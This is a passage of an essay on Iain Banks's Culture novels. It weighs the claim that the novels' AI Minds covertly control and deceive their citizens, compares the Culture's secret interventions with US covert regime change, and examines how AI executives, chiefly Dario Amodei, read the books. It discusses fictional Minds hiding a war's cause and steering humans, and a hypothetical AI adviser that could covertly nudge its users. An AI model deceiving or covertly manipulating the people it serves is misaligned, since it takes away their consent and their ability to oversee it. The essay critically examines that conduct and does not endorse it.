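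The Culture seems to have tried written rules. *Excession* mentions a "post-debacle steering committee report following the Azadian matter" and a list of allowed subterfuges. TV Tropes takes this to mean that something went wrong after the fall of Azad and that new rules followed. If so, SC's most successful operation came to look less successful, and someone in the Culture reviewed it, which is more accountability than *The Player of Games* suggests. Yet the committee evidently regulated deception without forbidding it, and Minds who knew of its report still plotted against the Affront.

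Another remedy is the slap-drone. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News recalls from *Surface Detail* that a misbehaving ship may be given one, as a human murderer is. This is humane and probably effective, but the offender has to be identified first.

A Mind named *Anticipation of a New Lover's Arrival* judges its colleagues most harshly. It compares them to the "kings of old", saying they scrambled for treasure and planned wars over it just like the humans they look down on. This challenges the usual argument for trusting Minds with so much power, which is that they have no such appetites. Most Minds behaved well in this crisis, but in a society with no outside check on them, that is not enough if a few can start a war.

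### The charge that the Culture is a dystopia

If Minds will deceive one another about a war, they might also deceive the humans in their care about much else. The Kirkus review of *Excession* described the Culture as "subtly controlled" by the Minds. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), an essay by a blogger known as Boris the Brave, takes this idea much further. The essay uses "oppositional reading", which means reading a novel against its obvious intention. Most of the books adopt the Culture's point of view, so the essay accepts a general claim about the Culture only if events in the story confirm it.

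The essay's main evidence is that the Culture's people are suspiciously alike. They descend from several species and number in the trillions, yet nearly all share the same values. Even Gurgeh, supposedly an extraordinary misfit, would pass unnoticed on Earth. The cults are tame, and nobody raises an army of clones, although the technology exists. The essay infers that the Minds keep the population docile, possibly by superb propaganda but more probably by altering its genes.

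The essay doesn't accept that high intelligence made the Minds good, because other civilizations in the novels have superintelligent machines with quite different values, and some Culture Minds drift away from the Culture's principles. It concludes that the older Minds stay in charge through force and surveillance of the others, and have permanently fixed the founders' values. On this view, the humans are pampered pets, and SC is a sham because Minds could build artificial agents far better than any human recruit.

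Some of the essay's original evidence was false. It named a ship, *Absconding with Style*, that had secretly hoarded supplies. When a reader asked about the ship, the author admitted that an AI program had invented it, and deleted the line. On Hacker News, the author also admitted to remembering *Excession* poorly, relying too much on a language model, and guessing that one Mind in a hundred was eccentric. These are bad mistakes in an essay about not believing what machines tell people. The novel would have supported the argument better, since its *Sleeper Service* hid a far more alarming stockpile than the invented ship did.

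### What the novels support

Minds do watch the Culture's citizens. Norman describes surveillance that covers every habitat, and notes that a government with worse intentions could use it for tyranny. Most people carry a terminal, a small device that connects them to everyone else and can summon help. Leach quotes a passage about people who fell off cliffs and whose terminals relayed their screams in time for a drone to catch them. She compares the Minds' role to a parent's, and points out that the Culture's cautionary tales begin with somebody leaving a terminal behind, as fairy tales begin with a child straying from the path. Citizens know about all this and can put the terminal down, so the objection from secrecy has little force against the surveillance itself, though nobody outside the Minds can check how they use what they see.

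Minds also withhold important facts from citizens. SC kept Azad secret from most of the Culture until it needed Gurgeh, and in *Excession* the plotters hid the cause of a war. This secrecy supports the essay better than any argument about personalities, because citizens can't vote sensibly on foreign affairs they have never heard of.

The essay may well be right about genes. Norman notes that the Culture has bred out some antisocial and prejudiced tendencies, and when Banks was asked what humanity would need to become like the Culture, he suggested genetic modification. But this was no secret in the novels, and a parent who spares a child an inherited disposition to cruelty has not obviously enslaved the child. It would be worrying if the Minds had removed people's tendency to disobey them, but the books offer no direct evidence of that.

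A scene in *Surface Detail* (2010) is more troubling than anything in the essay. A ship's Mind restores Lededje, a murdered woman from another civilization, in a simulated world and tells her that it has held back her memories of a traumatic experience while she settles in. Norman treats this as care for a frightened patient, and it plainly is. But the Mind must have learned enough about the memory to choose it, and it altered what she knew about her own death before she could agree. Telling her promptly meant the change wasn't kept secret, but she still hadn't consented to it. The case also makes the taboo on entering people's heads look less absolute than Banks suggested.

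Humans have a little more power than pets. In *Look to Windward*, Bregan Latrey wants to build a cable-car line across a wilderness on Masaq'. The Hub dislikes the idea and won't build it, but gives him the means to do so himself. Opponents start taking the line apart, and a long series of votes follows, including votes on who may vote. Latrey gets his way on condition that he doesn't do it again elsewhere. A commenter under the essay cites this feud to argue that citizens are more varied than the essay allows. It also shows that a Mind can lose an argument about its own habitat. But this was a local matter, and nobody held such a vote on what to do about the Excession.

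### What depends on distrusting the narrator

The argument from sameness is much weaker. A Hacker News commenter compares the novels to James Bond films, from which a viewer learns very little about England. Banks wrote mostly about spies, wars and emergencies, so readers see only a tiny and unusual sample of the Culture's trillions of citizens. For the same reason, defenders cannot generalize from the few contented households in the books. Banks did mention disturbed citizens in his 1994 essay, where he wrote that the Culture may divert megalomaniacs into virtual worlds they can rule without harming anyone.

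The absence of clone armies also has an ordinary explanation. Another commenter points out that almost any ship able to carry one is itself a person and would refuse. This restricts would-be conquerors, but the restriction is open and reasonable.

*The Player of Games* contradicts the essay's claim that the Culture designs drones' personalities to allow only acceptable behaviour. In a passage Leach quotes, the narrator says that a drone's character develops unpredictably and that the Culture accepts this as "the price to be paid for individuality". The essayist could answer that the narrator is an SC drone who lies to Gurgeh throughout the novel. That is a fair reason to discount the passage, which is even part of the drone's cover story, but it isn't evidence for the essay's claim.

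The same is true of the claim about fixed values. *Look to Windward* reports that perfect artificial minds always leave the physical galaxy at once, so the Culture builds its Minds with some imperfection. The essay is therefore right that the Culture has not made them perfectly reliable. But a society that had locked its Minds' values in place would be unlikely to have the *Grey Area*, which openly defies the rules and goes unpunished, or the Zetetic Elench, explorers who split off from the Culture some fifteen hundred years before *Excession*. One commenter recalls that Minds find very nasty work difficult and use SC to do it, but the *Killing Time*'s treatment of the *Attitude Adjuster* makes that hard to accept for every Mind. Another commenter calls SC a pressure valve for restless citizens, which is close to the essay's view.

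The essay's method is flawed because it applies its strict standard to only one side. It requires events to confirm a narrator's claim that the citizens are free, but immediately accepts the absence of rebels as proof that Minds suppress rebellion. No novel could pass this test, because the essay would have taken the presence of rebels as proof that the citizens were unhappy.

Several readers replied by quoting Banks's remark that the Culture was his "secular heaven". This settles what he intended, but a novelist can be wrong about whether his heaven is a good place to live. The better reply is that citizens may leave, as individuals do and as the Elench and the faction that opposed the Idiran war did. One reader wrote that pets can't leave, and another answered that his wife's cat comes and goes as it pleases. But even that cat has no say in how the family runs the house.

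Even the right to leave the Culture depends partly on a Mind. Linter needed the *Arbitrary*'s help to settle on Earth the way he wanted. The ship thought he was making a mistake, but agreed because it could not reasonably decide that he was mad. The story gives no hint that it secretly tried to change his mind. But if it had judged him insane, he would have had to appeal to another Mind.

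## Covert regime change by real states

Banks said the Culture could prove that its interventions generally help, but that proof is fictional. Real governments have also overthrown other governments in secret, and researchers have now read enough of their files to count the results. Between 1947 and 1989 the United States made sixty-four secret attempts to replace a foreign government, and thirty-nine of them failed. Civil war and mass killing were also more common afterwards in the target countries than elsewhere. This record counts less against Special Circumstances if poor judgment or selfishness caused it, since the Minds are supposed to be wiser and less selfish than any president.

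### Scholars of politics on the Culture

The novels interest scholars of international relations because the Culture does not need the oil, military bases or domestic votes that critics suspect are behind real invasions. Its failures therefore suggest what makes intervention difficult even for people who mean well.

Patrick Thaddeus Jackson, who has taught the novels for years, made this case on the blog Duck of Minerva when Banks died in 2013. He says the novels are about "the dilemma of liberal empire", in which a free society, far stronger than its neighbours, is tempted to use illiberal means for liberal ends. In *Outside Context Problems*, Jackson and Heilman (2008) called the Culture both a liberal utopia and a liberal empire. Jackson thinks its interventions go wrong when it takes too little account of "irrational" things such as religion. That fits the plot against Masaq', which began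 with a demand from heaven, better than the civil war on Chel, where the low castes had understandable reasons to hate their masters.

In a 2001 article about Special Circumstances, Chris Brown of the London School of Economics concluded that the Culture is Banks's idea of the best that the West could become if nothing were scarce, rather than the West itself. *Chris Brown on The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) compares the earlier novels to humanitarian intervention, the use of force to protect people in another country. It also mentions the "Responsibility to Protect", a principle endorsed by United Nations members in 2005 that allows other states to act through the Security Council when a government fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes.

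Brown does not oppose such wars, and his *A qualified defence of the use of force for 'humanitarian' reasons* (2001) appeared in a journal issue on Kosovo, the one British war that Banks supported. But *The Politics of International Political Theory* (Lang and Albert) explains that he takes opposition to universal values seriously, because it can come from a principled resistance to colonialism as well as from selfishness. On that view, people who refuse help deserve a hearing even when the helper is right, but SC acts in secret, so they never get the chance to refuse.

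For this reason, SC's closest real counterpart is a secret service that topples governments, and comparing SC to humanitarian intervention makes it look better than it is. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's approval, but it did so openly. Its governments had to defend the campaign to their voters, and Yugoslavia sued ten of them at the International Court of Justice, although the court eventually decided that it had no jurisdiction. The people of Azad and Chel could not challenge SC in these ways, because they did not know who was acting on them.

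In *A Liberal Order Beyond Earth* (2020), the sociologist Werner Binder uses an argument from Max Weber to explain why an open society would keep such a service. Weber told students in 1919 that anyone who enters politics makes a pact with "diabolical powers", because politics relies on force and good intentions can have terrible results. His example was the Quakers, whose pacifism kept them from fighting for their own ideals in the American War of Independence. Binder concludes that pacifists survive only under the protection of people who will fight, and that liberal societies may similarly have to break their own principles sometimes. SC does this for the Culture, so that other citizens can keep a clear conscience and disown its agents when something goes wrong.

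This account explains convincingly how the Culture lives with SC, but it is a weaker defence of what SC does. Self-defence may justify keeping warships, but it doesn't justify choosing another planet's president. Weber's Quakers faced a war close to home, whereas neither Azad nor Chel could seriously threaten the Culture.

### Sixty-four secret attempts

Covert regime change is an old practice. Venice planned or attempted about two hundred political assassinations abroad between 1415 and 1525. For most of history, though, the records are too sparse to show how well such plots worked. *Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke, 2018) studies the United States in the Cold War because declassified files, congressional inquiries and journalists have exposed much of what it did.

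She classes an attempt to overthrow another government as overt if a state openly uses its armed forces, and covert if the state hides its part. A covert attempt may involve assassinating a leader, staging a coup, manipulating an election or helping dissidents. Using these definitions, she found six overt American attempts and sixty-four covert ones, forty-five more covert attempts than the largest earlier academic study had listed.

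O'Rourke counts an operation as a success if a government backed by the United States took power, which happened in twenty-five of the covert cases, or 39 per cent. She also sorts the cases by purpose. The following counts, tallied from her list, leave out two operations that Washington called off before they began.

| Purpose | Covert attempts | US-backed side took power |
|---|---|---|
| Overthrow a military rival or break up its alliance | 23 | 3 |
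| Stop a state from taking a threatening step, such as joining a rival alliance | 24 | 12 |
| Preserve American dominance over a weaker state | 17 | 10 |

Covert regime change worked least well against the countries that most worried Washington. Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Roundtable 13-3*, a set of reviews of the book, that success was most likely against weak states that were both democracies and American allies. The Culture is always much stronger than the societies it reforms, so the last row of the table is the fairest comparison with SC. Seven of the seventeen attempts in that row still failed.

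Four of the six overt interventions succeeded. Six cases are too few to prove much, but the difference fits O'Rourke's account, in which leaders choose secrecy because it is cheaper and accept a lower chance of success in return. When the result matters enough, they send troops. SC also chose secrecy on Chel, though it had no need to economize.

O'Rourke defines success from the intervener's point of view. By her measure, Chel would count as a success because SC's candidate became president, even though billions then died. Azad would count as a failure because the Culture installed nobody after the emperor's death. The measure suits her question of whether regime change served American interests, but it can't show whether regime change helped anyone in the target country.

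### What happened to the targets

O'Rourke also followed the countries over the next ten years. According to Rovner and colleagues, governments the United States had installed were no less likely than untargeted ones to get into a military dispute with it. They did not trade with it more or vote with it more often at the United Nations. Governments that survived an attempt became considerably more hostile. Civil war and mass killing were more likely in targeted countries, especially where the attempt had failed.

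*Rule by Secrecy* (2026), an article on the campaigning website Antiwar.com, quotes two figures from her work. Targeted states were 6.7 times more likely to have a military dispute with the United States in the following decade, and successful operations made mass killing 2.8 times more likely. The first figure should be read with care, because the academic reviewers attribute the increase in disputes to failed operations.

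Failed plots could do so much damage partly because people found out about them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2019) quotes O'Rourke's finding that most of the operations did not stay covert and many had unforeseen consequences. A government that survives a plot has good reason to arrest its opponents and seek a powerful ally. After the Bay of Pigs landing failed in 1961, Fidel Castro's government rounded up many thousands of suspected enemies. The next year it accepted Soviet nuclear missiles, partly to deter another invasion.

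Alexander Downes has studied foreign-imposed regime change more broadly, and most of the cases are open invasions. He and Jonathan Monten counted a hundred regime changes since 1815. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Downes finds that regime change makes civil war more likely in the target country, makes its leaders more likely to lose power violently, and does not make conflict with the intervener less likely.

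He gives two main reasons. First, overthrowing a government can break up its army and send thousands of armed men home with a grievance, as happened in Iraq in 2003. Second, a leader who owes his position to foreigners must satisfy both them and his own people, who usually want different things, so he risks a rebellion if he obeys his patron and removal if he doesn't.

Both problems can arise even when the intervener isn't greedy. On Chel, the army changed hands instead of breaking up, but a war of revenge still followed. Holse, the servant whom the Culture sets up as a politician in *Matter*, will be in the position that Downes describes as soon as his voters want something his sponsors dislike. The sponsors' kindness might make the conflict gentler, but Holse would still have to choose between them and his voters.

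Some cases on O'Rourke's list are much easier to defend. She counts American support for the Polish opposition from 1981 to 1989 as a success. The CIA secretly paid for printing equipment and other help for Solidarity, a trade union that had about ten million members before the government banned it. Open payments would have exposed its activists to charges of treason. When the government allowed partly free elections in 1989, Solidarity won all but one of the seats it could contest.

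The objection from consent is weak here, because the Poles had chosen the cause themselves and the Americans only helped them pursue it. But because the funding was secret, ordinary members could not decide whether they wanted a foreign spy agency's money. It is also unclear how much the money achieved. The Soviet Union's decision not to send in troops probably mattered more.

### Iran in 1953

O'Rourke also counts the overthrow of Mohammad Mossadegh as a success. In 1951, Iran's parliament nationalized the British-owned oil industry, and Mossadegh, who had led the campaign, became prime minister. Britain organized a boycott of Iranian oil and asked the Americans to help remove him. The Truman administration was wary, but the Eisenhower administration, fearing that a weakened Iran would fall to the communists, agreed.

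The fullest inside account of the 1953 coup in Iran is a secret history that Donald Wilber, one of the CIA's planners, wrote in 1954 and *The New York Times* published in 2000. The CIA and British intelligence planted hostile articles in the press, paid members of parliament and pressed the reluctant shah to sign a decree dismissing Mossadegh. Iranian agents posing as communists threatened religious leaders and bombed a cleric's house to make devout Iranians fear a communist takeover. On the night of 15 August, troops loyal to Mossadegh arrested the officer who brought the decree, and the shah fled abroad. CIA headquarters was ready to give up. But on 19 August, crowds and army units seized Tehran, and General Fazlollah Zahedi became prime minister. Some two to three hundred people died in the fighting. The shah returned and ruled increasingly harshly until the revolution of 1979.

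Secrecy affected how Iranians judged their own government. Mossadegh gave them real reasons to oppose him, including a referendum on dissolving parliament in which voters for and against had to use separate polling places. But people who turned on him out of fear of communism were partly reacting to a threat that the CIA had staged. They might have reached the same view from his actual conduct, but the forged evidence kept them from finding out whether they would have.

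Secrecy also affected what Americans learned about the 1953 coup in Iran. The public had no part in the decision, and the coup looked like an easy victory to officials long before they saw the harm it did. The CIA helped overthrow the president of Guatemala the following year. In 1989 the State Department published a volume of official documents on Iran in these years that left out the coup completely. Historians protested, and Congress passed a law in 1991 requiring a more honest record, but a fuller volume did not appear until 2017. By then the CIA had admitted to destroying many of its files on the coup.

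Partly for this reason, historians still dispute how much the CIA achieved. Some think Mossadegh would have stayed in power without its plot. Others attribute his fall mainly to Iranian officers, clerics and merchants who wanted him gone anyway. This dispute also makes it hard for them to agree on whether the operation did good.

The coup's longest-lasting effect was distrust. When students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, many of them believed that its staff were preparing another coup like the one in 1953. An open intervention would also have made enemies, but a country that has used its embassy to hide a coup will find it hard to convince anyone that its diplomats are only diplomats. The United States did not officially acknowledge a significant role in the coup until 2000.

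### What it would take to prove that interventions help

Like Contact, a researcher who wants to show that interventions help needs comparable societies that outsiders left alone, and these are hard to find. O'Rourke argues that the United States acted only where it had a long-running disagreement with a government and could see a plausible replacement for it. A country with an organized opposition waiting to take over is already prone to civil war, so some of the violence after American operations might have happened anyway. Statistical corrections can account only for differences that researchers have measured.

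Contact's figures might instead overstate how much its interventions help. If Jacobs is right that the Culture prefers to mentor societies that already have hopeful features, many of them would have improved without it. A school that admits only clever children will have good exam results even if the teaching is poor. Earth, as one of the Culture's controls, would be useful only for judging interventions in societies that were about as promising as Earth in 1977. The most reliable method would be to choose at random which suitable planets to help, but those left out would have good reason to object.

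In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. Luck often decides whether a bullet hits, so the comparison resembles a randomized experiment. Countries moved towards democracy more often when an autocrat was killed than when he survived. This is some of the best evidence that removing a tyrant can help. It doesn't show that a secret foreign campaign would have the same effect, since such a campaign usually does far more to a country than kill one person.

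A fair test also needs a measure of success that the target society accepts. Votes at the United Nations may have mattered to Washington, but Iranians might have cared more about their oil, their newspapers or the price of bread. On Chel, a priest and a low-caste soldier would have wanted opposite results. An intervener that keeps its plan secret can't ask people which measure they prefer. It could look at what they have already demanded through parties, strikes or petitions, as the Poles did through Solidarity. Asking them afterwards is less reliable if the intervener has spent years shaping their opinions.

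Whether an intervention looks successful can depend on when it is judged. The Iranian operation looked like a success to the Americans after ten years and a disaster after twenty-six. The Culture took centuries to judge its war against the Idirans. Binder recalls that millions of citizens protested by going into digital hibernation, asking to be woken only when the Culture could prove statistically that the war had been justified. The Culture woke them after calculating that the war had prevented more suffering than it caused.

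The sleepers' demand was admirable because it set a standard in advance that the Culture might fail to meet. But they left the calculation to the Culture, which had fought the war, and suffering that never happened is easy to overestimate. The result also didn't satisfy everyone. Perosteck Balveda, an SC agent who had served in the war, was among the sleepers the Culture woke, and she chose to die a few months later.

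Finally, any estimate of how often covert regime change works must include the failures. Before O'Rourke compiled her list, anyone who judged by the famous cases in Iran, Guatemala and Cuba would have had a poor idea of the success rate. Her list includes only operations that left a trace, so it may omit successes that stayed secret and failures too small for anyone to notice. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 39 per cent.

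Medicine had a similar problem when drug companies published good results and withheld bad ones. Leading medical journals responded by refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered before they began. SC could similarly give an outside body a sealed account of each operation, including its aim and measure of success, before starting it. SC could then no longer omit its failures or choose a flattering measure afterwards, though this would not make the operation right.

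### Where the comparison breaks down

O'Rourke's figures describe a state acting for its own safety, and she rejects the idea that a wish to spread American values explains the operations. *The Dangers of Romanticizing Regime Change*, a review in The National Interest, concludes that there was nothing liberal about more than five dozen secret attempts to overthrow foreign governments. Defenders of the Culture can therefore say that nobody has ever tried the policy Banks imagined, and that the harm done by self-interested interventions tells us little about what benevolent ones would do.

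The Minds should also make fewer mistakes. They can listen to almost everyone on a planet and spend years studying it, whereas two American administrations disagreed about whether to remove the same Iranian prime minister. Banks says Contact and SC could almost guarantee success. If so, they would avoid most of the failed attempts that did so much harm in the American cases.

But some of the causes of the American failures have little to do with greed or ignorance. The reviewers of O'Rourke's book were puzzled that the United States kept using a method that usually failed. Joshua Rovner, who introduced their discussion, suggests that leaders gamble more readily when they expect to escape the blame. The Minds who provoked the Affront in *Excession* took such a gamble, even though they had excellent information and believed they were acting for the good of the Affront's victims.

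In an 1859 essay on non-intervention, John Stuart Mill argued that people who receive their freedom from outsiders seldom keep it, because they have not developed the habits and loyalties that come from winning it themselves. If he was right, a generous rescuer would face this problem as much as a selfish one, and a secret rescuer could make it worse by letting people think they had freed themselves. Mill, who had spent most of his career at the East India Company when it governed much of India, made an exception for peoples he considered barbarous, who he thought might benefit from foreign rule.

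## How AI company leaders have read the Culture

Some of the keenest readers of the Culture novels today run companies with unusual power over other people's lives, like the one where Mill spent his career, which had practised foreign rule before he wrote about it. The heads of several firms that build advanced AI have praised Banks in public, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic ended an influential essay by discussing *The Player of Games*. The remarks critics quote most often are about the Culture's machines and abundance, and don't mention Special Circumstances.

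### The admirers

In 2018 Elon Musk, whose companies build rockets and AI, wrote on Twitter that he was "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". The next year he advised a reader to try *The Player of Games* and *Surface Detail* before *Excession*, which is also the name of the office that manages his fortune. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects these statements and several others. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the series "brilliant" in 2018 and later "the best picture of a post-AGI future" (AGI is a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta put *The Player of Games* on his public reading list in 2015. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite" while Amazon was planning a television version of the novels, which was never made.

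The evidence that Sam Altman of OpenAI admires the Culture is weaker. Boucher and McAvan name him among the declared admirers in their abstract, but in the paper itself they say only that commentators associate his company's vision with the Culture.

Several journalists have wondered whether these men understood the books, since Banks was a socialist who disliked the very rich. The novelist Charles Stross, whom Boucher and McAvan quote, says more generally that technology billionaires have mistaken cautionary tales for a road map. That criticism doesn't fit Banks very well, because he wanted to live in the Culture himself, and an executive who wants to live there agrees with him.

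The charge that AI company leaders misread the Culture is stronger on ownership. Nobody in the Culture owns a Mind, because Minds are citizens, whereas an AI company owns its models and sells access to them. A billionaire who says he admires the Culture would have no company or shares if he lived there, and his vote would count the same as his neighbour's.

Hassabis has also said that the novels show "how the universe would look after humanity has built AI". In the fiction, though, people from Earth did not build the Minds. Readers naturally imagine themselves aboard the Culture ship that visits Earth, but Banks places them among the people on the planet, which the ship makes part of a control group.

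### "A winning strategy"

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is mostly about what could go right with AI. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is cleverer than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and asks what it could do for health, poverty, government and work in the five to ten years after it arrives. He dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, thinks it dangerous to see companies as "unilaterally shaping the world", and complains that a science-fiction tone makes people take the future less seriously. Near the end he discusses Banks, acknowledging in a footnote that this breaks his rule against science fiction.

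Amodei starts from the game of Azad, in which a player's strategy tends to reflect the player's politics. When Gurgeh beats the emperor, the Culture's values therefore beat those of a society built on ruthless competition, at that society's own game. Amodei concludes that these values are "a winning strategy", and gives a reason that doesn't depend on the novel. He thinks they are the sum of many small decisions that are each hard to argue with. If we can stop a child from dying of disease, we should, and other people's children have the same claim, so we should work together to save them too. Similar steps lead from the feeling that an attacker deserves punishment to the idea that punishment should be the same for everyone, and eventually to the rule of law. Destructive impulses don't add up in this way. He therefore thinks humanity was already heading towards democracy, at least as a "statistical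 tendency", and that AI could get it there sooner.

This is plausible as an account of moral progress. Slavery was once legal in most of the world, and today no government defends it. But the novel gives the argument much less support than Amodei suggests, because "winning" can mean beating an opponent or persuading him. Gurgeh beats the emperor, Nicosar, but doesn't persuade him. The Culture's style of play disgusts Nicosar, and his subjects see only staged matches. The game doesn't lead anyone in Azad to take any of Amodei's small steps.

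Gurgeh's victory was also part of a secret operation that began with blackmail and used an armed drone to keep him alive. Amodei lists autonomy among the basic intuitions that make the Culture's values so hard to resist, yet SC overrode Gurgeh's autonomy to get him to play. If the novel is evidence of anything, it is that a society can live by such values at home while breaking them to win abroad.

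Amodei could answer that he was comparing two styles of play, and that SC's plot doesn't change how the pieces moved. That is a fair defence of a closing illustration, but he also draws a conclusion about where real societies are heading, so it matters whether the Culture's values would have won without the drone. Contact also claims a "statistical tendency" for its good works, and its intervention on Chel showed how much suffering a good average can hide.

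### Which proposals could be covert

Amodei doesn't expect the tendency to be enough on its own. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy, since it could give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies takes the lead in AI by securing its chip supply, expanding quickly and delaying its rivals. The coalition would use military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up the competition. He hopes this could produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

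Most of Amodei's proposals would work in the open, but each has a secret version that might tempt a government or company. The last column of the table lists possibilities that he does not propose.

| Proposal | As Amodei describes it | A covert version |
|---|---|---|
| Delay rivals | Block or slow their access to chips and chip-making equipment | Sabotage their factories |
| Stick and carrot | Offer AI's benefits to countries that support the coalition | Pay or threaten individual politicians in secret |
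| Information war | Counter hostile propaganda and open channels that autocrats can't block | Run the channels under a false name |
| Help for dissidents | Put an expert AI adviser "in everyone's pocket" | Steer its users towards a movement that a foreign power prefers |
| Economic advice | Persuade governments to adopt AI planners while respecting self-determination | Give advice that serves the supplier |
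| Disease control | Release altered mosquitoes that can't spread disease | Release them without telling the people who live there |

The stick and the carrot almost have to be open, because a government can't respond to a threat or an offer it doesn't know about. The objection from consent still applies, since people in an autocracy choose neither their rulers nor the coalition trying to isolate them. But they can at least find out who is putting pressure on their country.

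Accountability is a harder problem for the coalition, which would be stronger than anyone who might want to check it. Amodei admits that its success would need "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to reward and when to threaten, and that is a reason to worry. Constitutions provide for courts and elections because the people who wrote them did not expect every government to be wise. His plan also depends on close cooperation with private AI companies, and his own company could profit from a policy that holds back foreign competitors.

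Amodei writes that it "probably isn't necessary to deliver propaganda", and that countering attacks and letting information flow should be enough. This is very different from what SC does, though "probably" leaves some room for propaganda by a government that thinks it is losing. An open channel can also have secret funding, as Radio Free Europe did. From 1950 it broadcast news to communist countries that censored their own. It asked the American public for donations, but most of its money came from the CIA. After this came out, Congress took over the funding openly in the early 1970s, and the station went on broadcasting. Its listeners evidently still wanted the news when they knew who was paying for it, so the secrecy had helped the station less than the CIA supposed.

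The AI adviser for dissidents is the proposal closest to the Culture's methods. Amodei models it on Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian ruler Slobodan Milošević in 2000 and has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold over a country. A woman who asks the adviser how to organize a strike knows what she is using, and the strike is her own idea, so she is more like the Poles in Solidarity than like Gurgeh. But whoever builds the adviser could make it recommend one opposition party over another, or encourage a protest on a day that suits a foreign ministry. She could not easily tell, because she would not see the adviser's private conversations with millions of other people.

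Amodei says that a properly designed AI would not want to break laws, yet an adviser that dictators are "powerless to block" would break the law in every dictatorship. Few people would miss those laws, but somebody has to decide which laws an AI may ignore. A company that decided this in private would be doing what Contact does.

The objection from consent also applies to the mosquitoes, in a less political form. Amodei likes the idea because it needs only "one or a few centralized actions", whereas a vaccination campaign must reach millions of people one at a time. But a vaccination campaign also has to ask each of those people, while mosquitoes can be released without asking them. Most families who have lost children to malaria would be delighted with the result, but if they later learned that foreigners had done it in secret, they might trust the next clinic less. In 2011 the CIA used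 a hepatitis vaccination drive in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden, which gave parents a reason to suspect real vaccinators once the story came out.

In the essay, Amodei shows more respect for the people he wants to help than SC does. He worries about how to respect self-determination, doubts that governments should hand economic policy to an AI, and doesn't think it's right to coerce people who refuse the new technologies.

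Amodei's more recent writing also favours openness. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls a sequel to the first. According to Axios, he thinks humanity will get through the transition only if governments and AI leaders are candid with people. The essay begins with the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*, whose heroine, an astronomer, would like to ask an alien civilization how it survived its own "technological adolescence". Humans could consider the answer and then ignore it. In Banks's novels, Contact intervenes without being asked, and SC doesn't leave people free to ignore its guidance.

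### Heath's less flattering explanation

Seven years before Amodei, Heath had also asked why the Culture wins, and he came to a less comforting answer. He builds on Richard Dawkins's idea of a meme, a piece of culture that is copied from person to person much as a gene is copied from parent to child. Some memes, such as cooking food over a fire, spread because they are useful, while others are just good at spreading. A chain letter does nothing for the people who forward it, but it keeps spreading as long as a few recipients send enough copies.

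According to Heath, a culture can succeed through strong institutions or by being contagious. Chinese culture spread largely through institutions such as the civil service and its examinations, and did not travel far beyond them. The Chinese who sailed to Africa in the fifteenth century found nothing they wanted and went home, whereas European ships carried priests, who saw millions of souls to save and stayed. In Banks's world, contagion is the only way left to succeed, so the most contagious culture wins. Amodei thinks the Culture's values win because they are hard to argue with, but on Heath's account they could win just as easily if people merely found them hard to resist.

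Such values would spread under either explanation, so their spread doesn't show which is right. A better test would be whether people keep the values after they have heard the case against them and have a real chance to give them up. Covert intervention ruins that test. If SC secretly helps liberal politicians into office on a hundred planets, nobody can cite those planets as proof that liberal values win on their merits. Anyone who believes Amodei's argument therefore has a reason to want the competition to be open.

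Heath also sharpens the objection from self-interest. In the passage he quotes from *Use of Weapons*, Beychae doubts that the Culture is disinterested. He suspects it of believing that machines should run every civilization, and adds, "Fewer people want that." When SC keeps politicians who deny machines' rights out of power, the Minds who approve the operation have a stake in the outcome. They may still be right. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, had an interest in abolition, and his cause was just. But he had to argue for it in front of people who could answer him, while SC acts in secret.

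The obvious reply to Heath's claim that the Culture "exists only to reproduce itself" is that it doesn't need converts. It discourages immigration and lets whole factions leave. It did not organize Azad after the empire fell, left the Affront as they were and ignored Earth. A commenter under Heath's essay adds that every society tries to pass itself on, so the comparison with the Borg would fit any of them. Even the Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, tried to spread their beliefs.

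These are good reasons to reject Heath's strongest claim. The weaker claim that the Culture needs to intervene still stands, because an intervention can make its people feel useful whether or not the other society ends up resembling their own.

An AI company cannot use this reply, because it does need converts, in the form of customers. This makes one passage in Amodei's essay uncomfortable. He describes an "opt-out problem", in which people refuse the benefits of AI, and compares them with opponents of vaccines and with Luddites, who resisted machinery. He fears that the people least able to make good decisions will reject technology that could help them decide better, and suggests that AI might improve their understanding of science. He rules out coercion and expects most people to come round in time. But some of those who opt out will have good reasons, such as privacy or a wish to do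 their own thinking. An AI that persuades people to use AI also has a conflict of interest, like the adviser who earns a commission on the pension he recommends.

Heath is concerned with the needs of those who help, while Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, considers why people might want such helpers to rule them. In "Machina deus", a post on his blog Continuations, he argues that beneath its numbers and footnotes, Amodei's essay shows a deep longing to submit to gods. He points to the title, which comes from a poem, and to phrases such as "transcendent beauty". He also asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, whom it associated with the words "loving grace", and it named Jesus Christ. Claude's answer shows where the phrase comes from but not what Amodei wants, and the essay warns against seeing technology in religious terms. The AI it describes is also unlike a god, since it mostly does research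 and gives advice.

Wenger is more persuasive about the novels. He thinks they convey what life under kind machines would be like, a paradise with "a vague sense of being played with". He also warns that people may be unable to get rid of gods once they have called them. His warning applies even if every proposal in Amodei's essay begins openly and with general consent, because people who agree to depend on an AI may later become unable to manage without it.

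### Special Circumstances as a licence for harm

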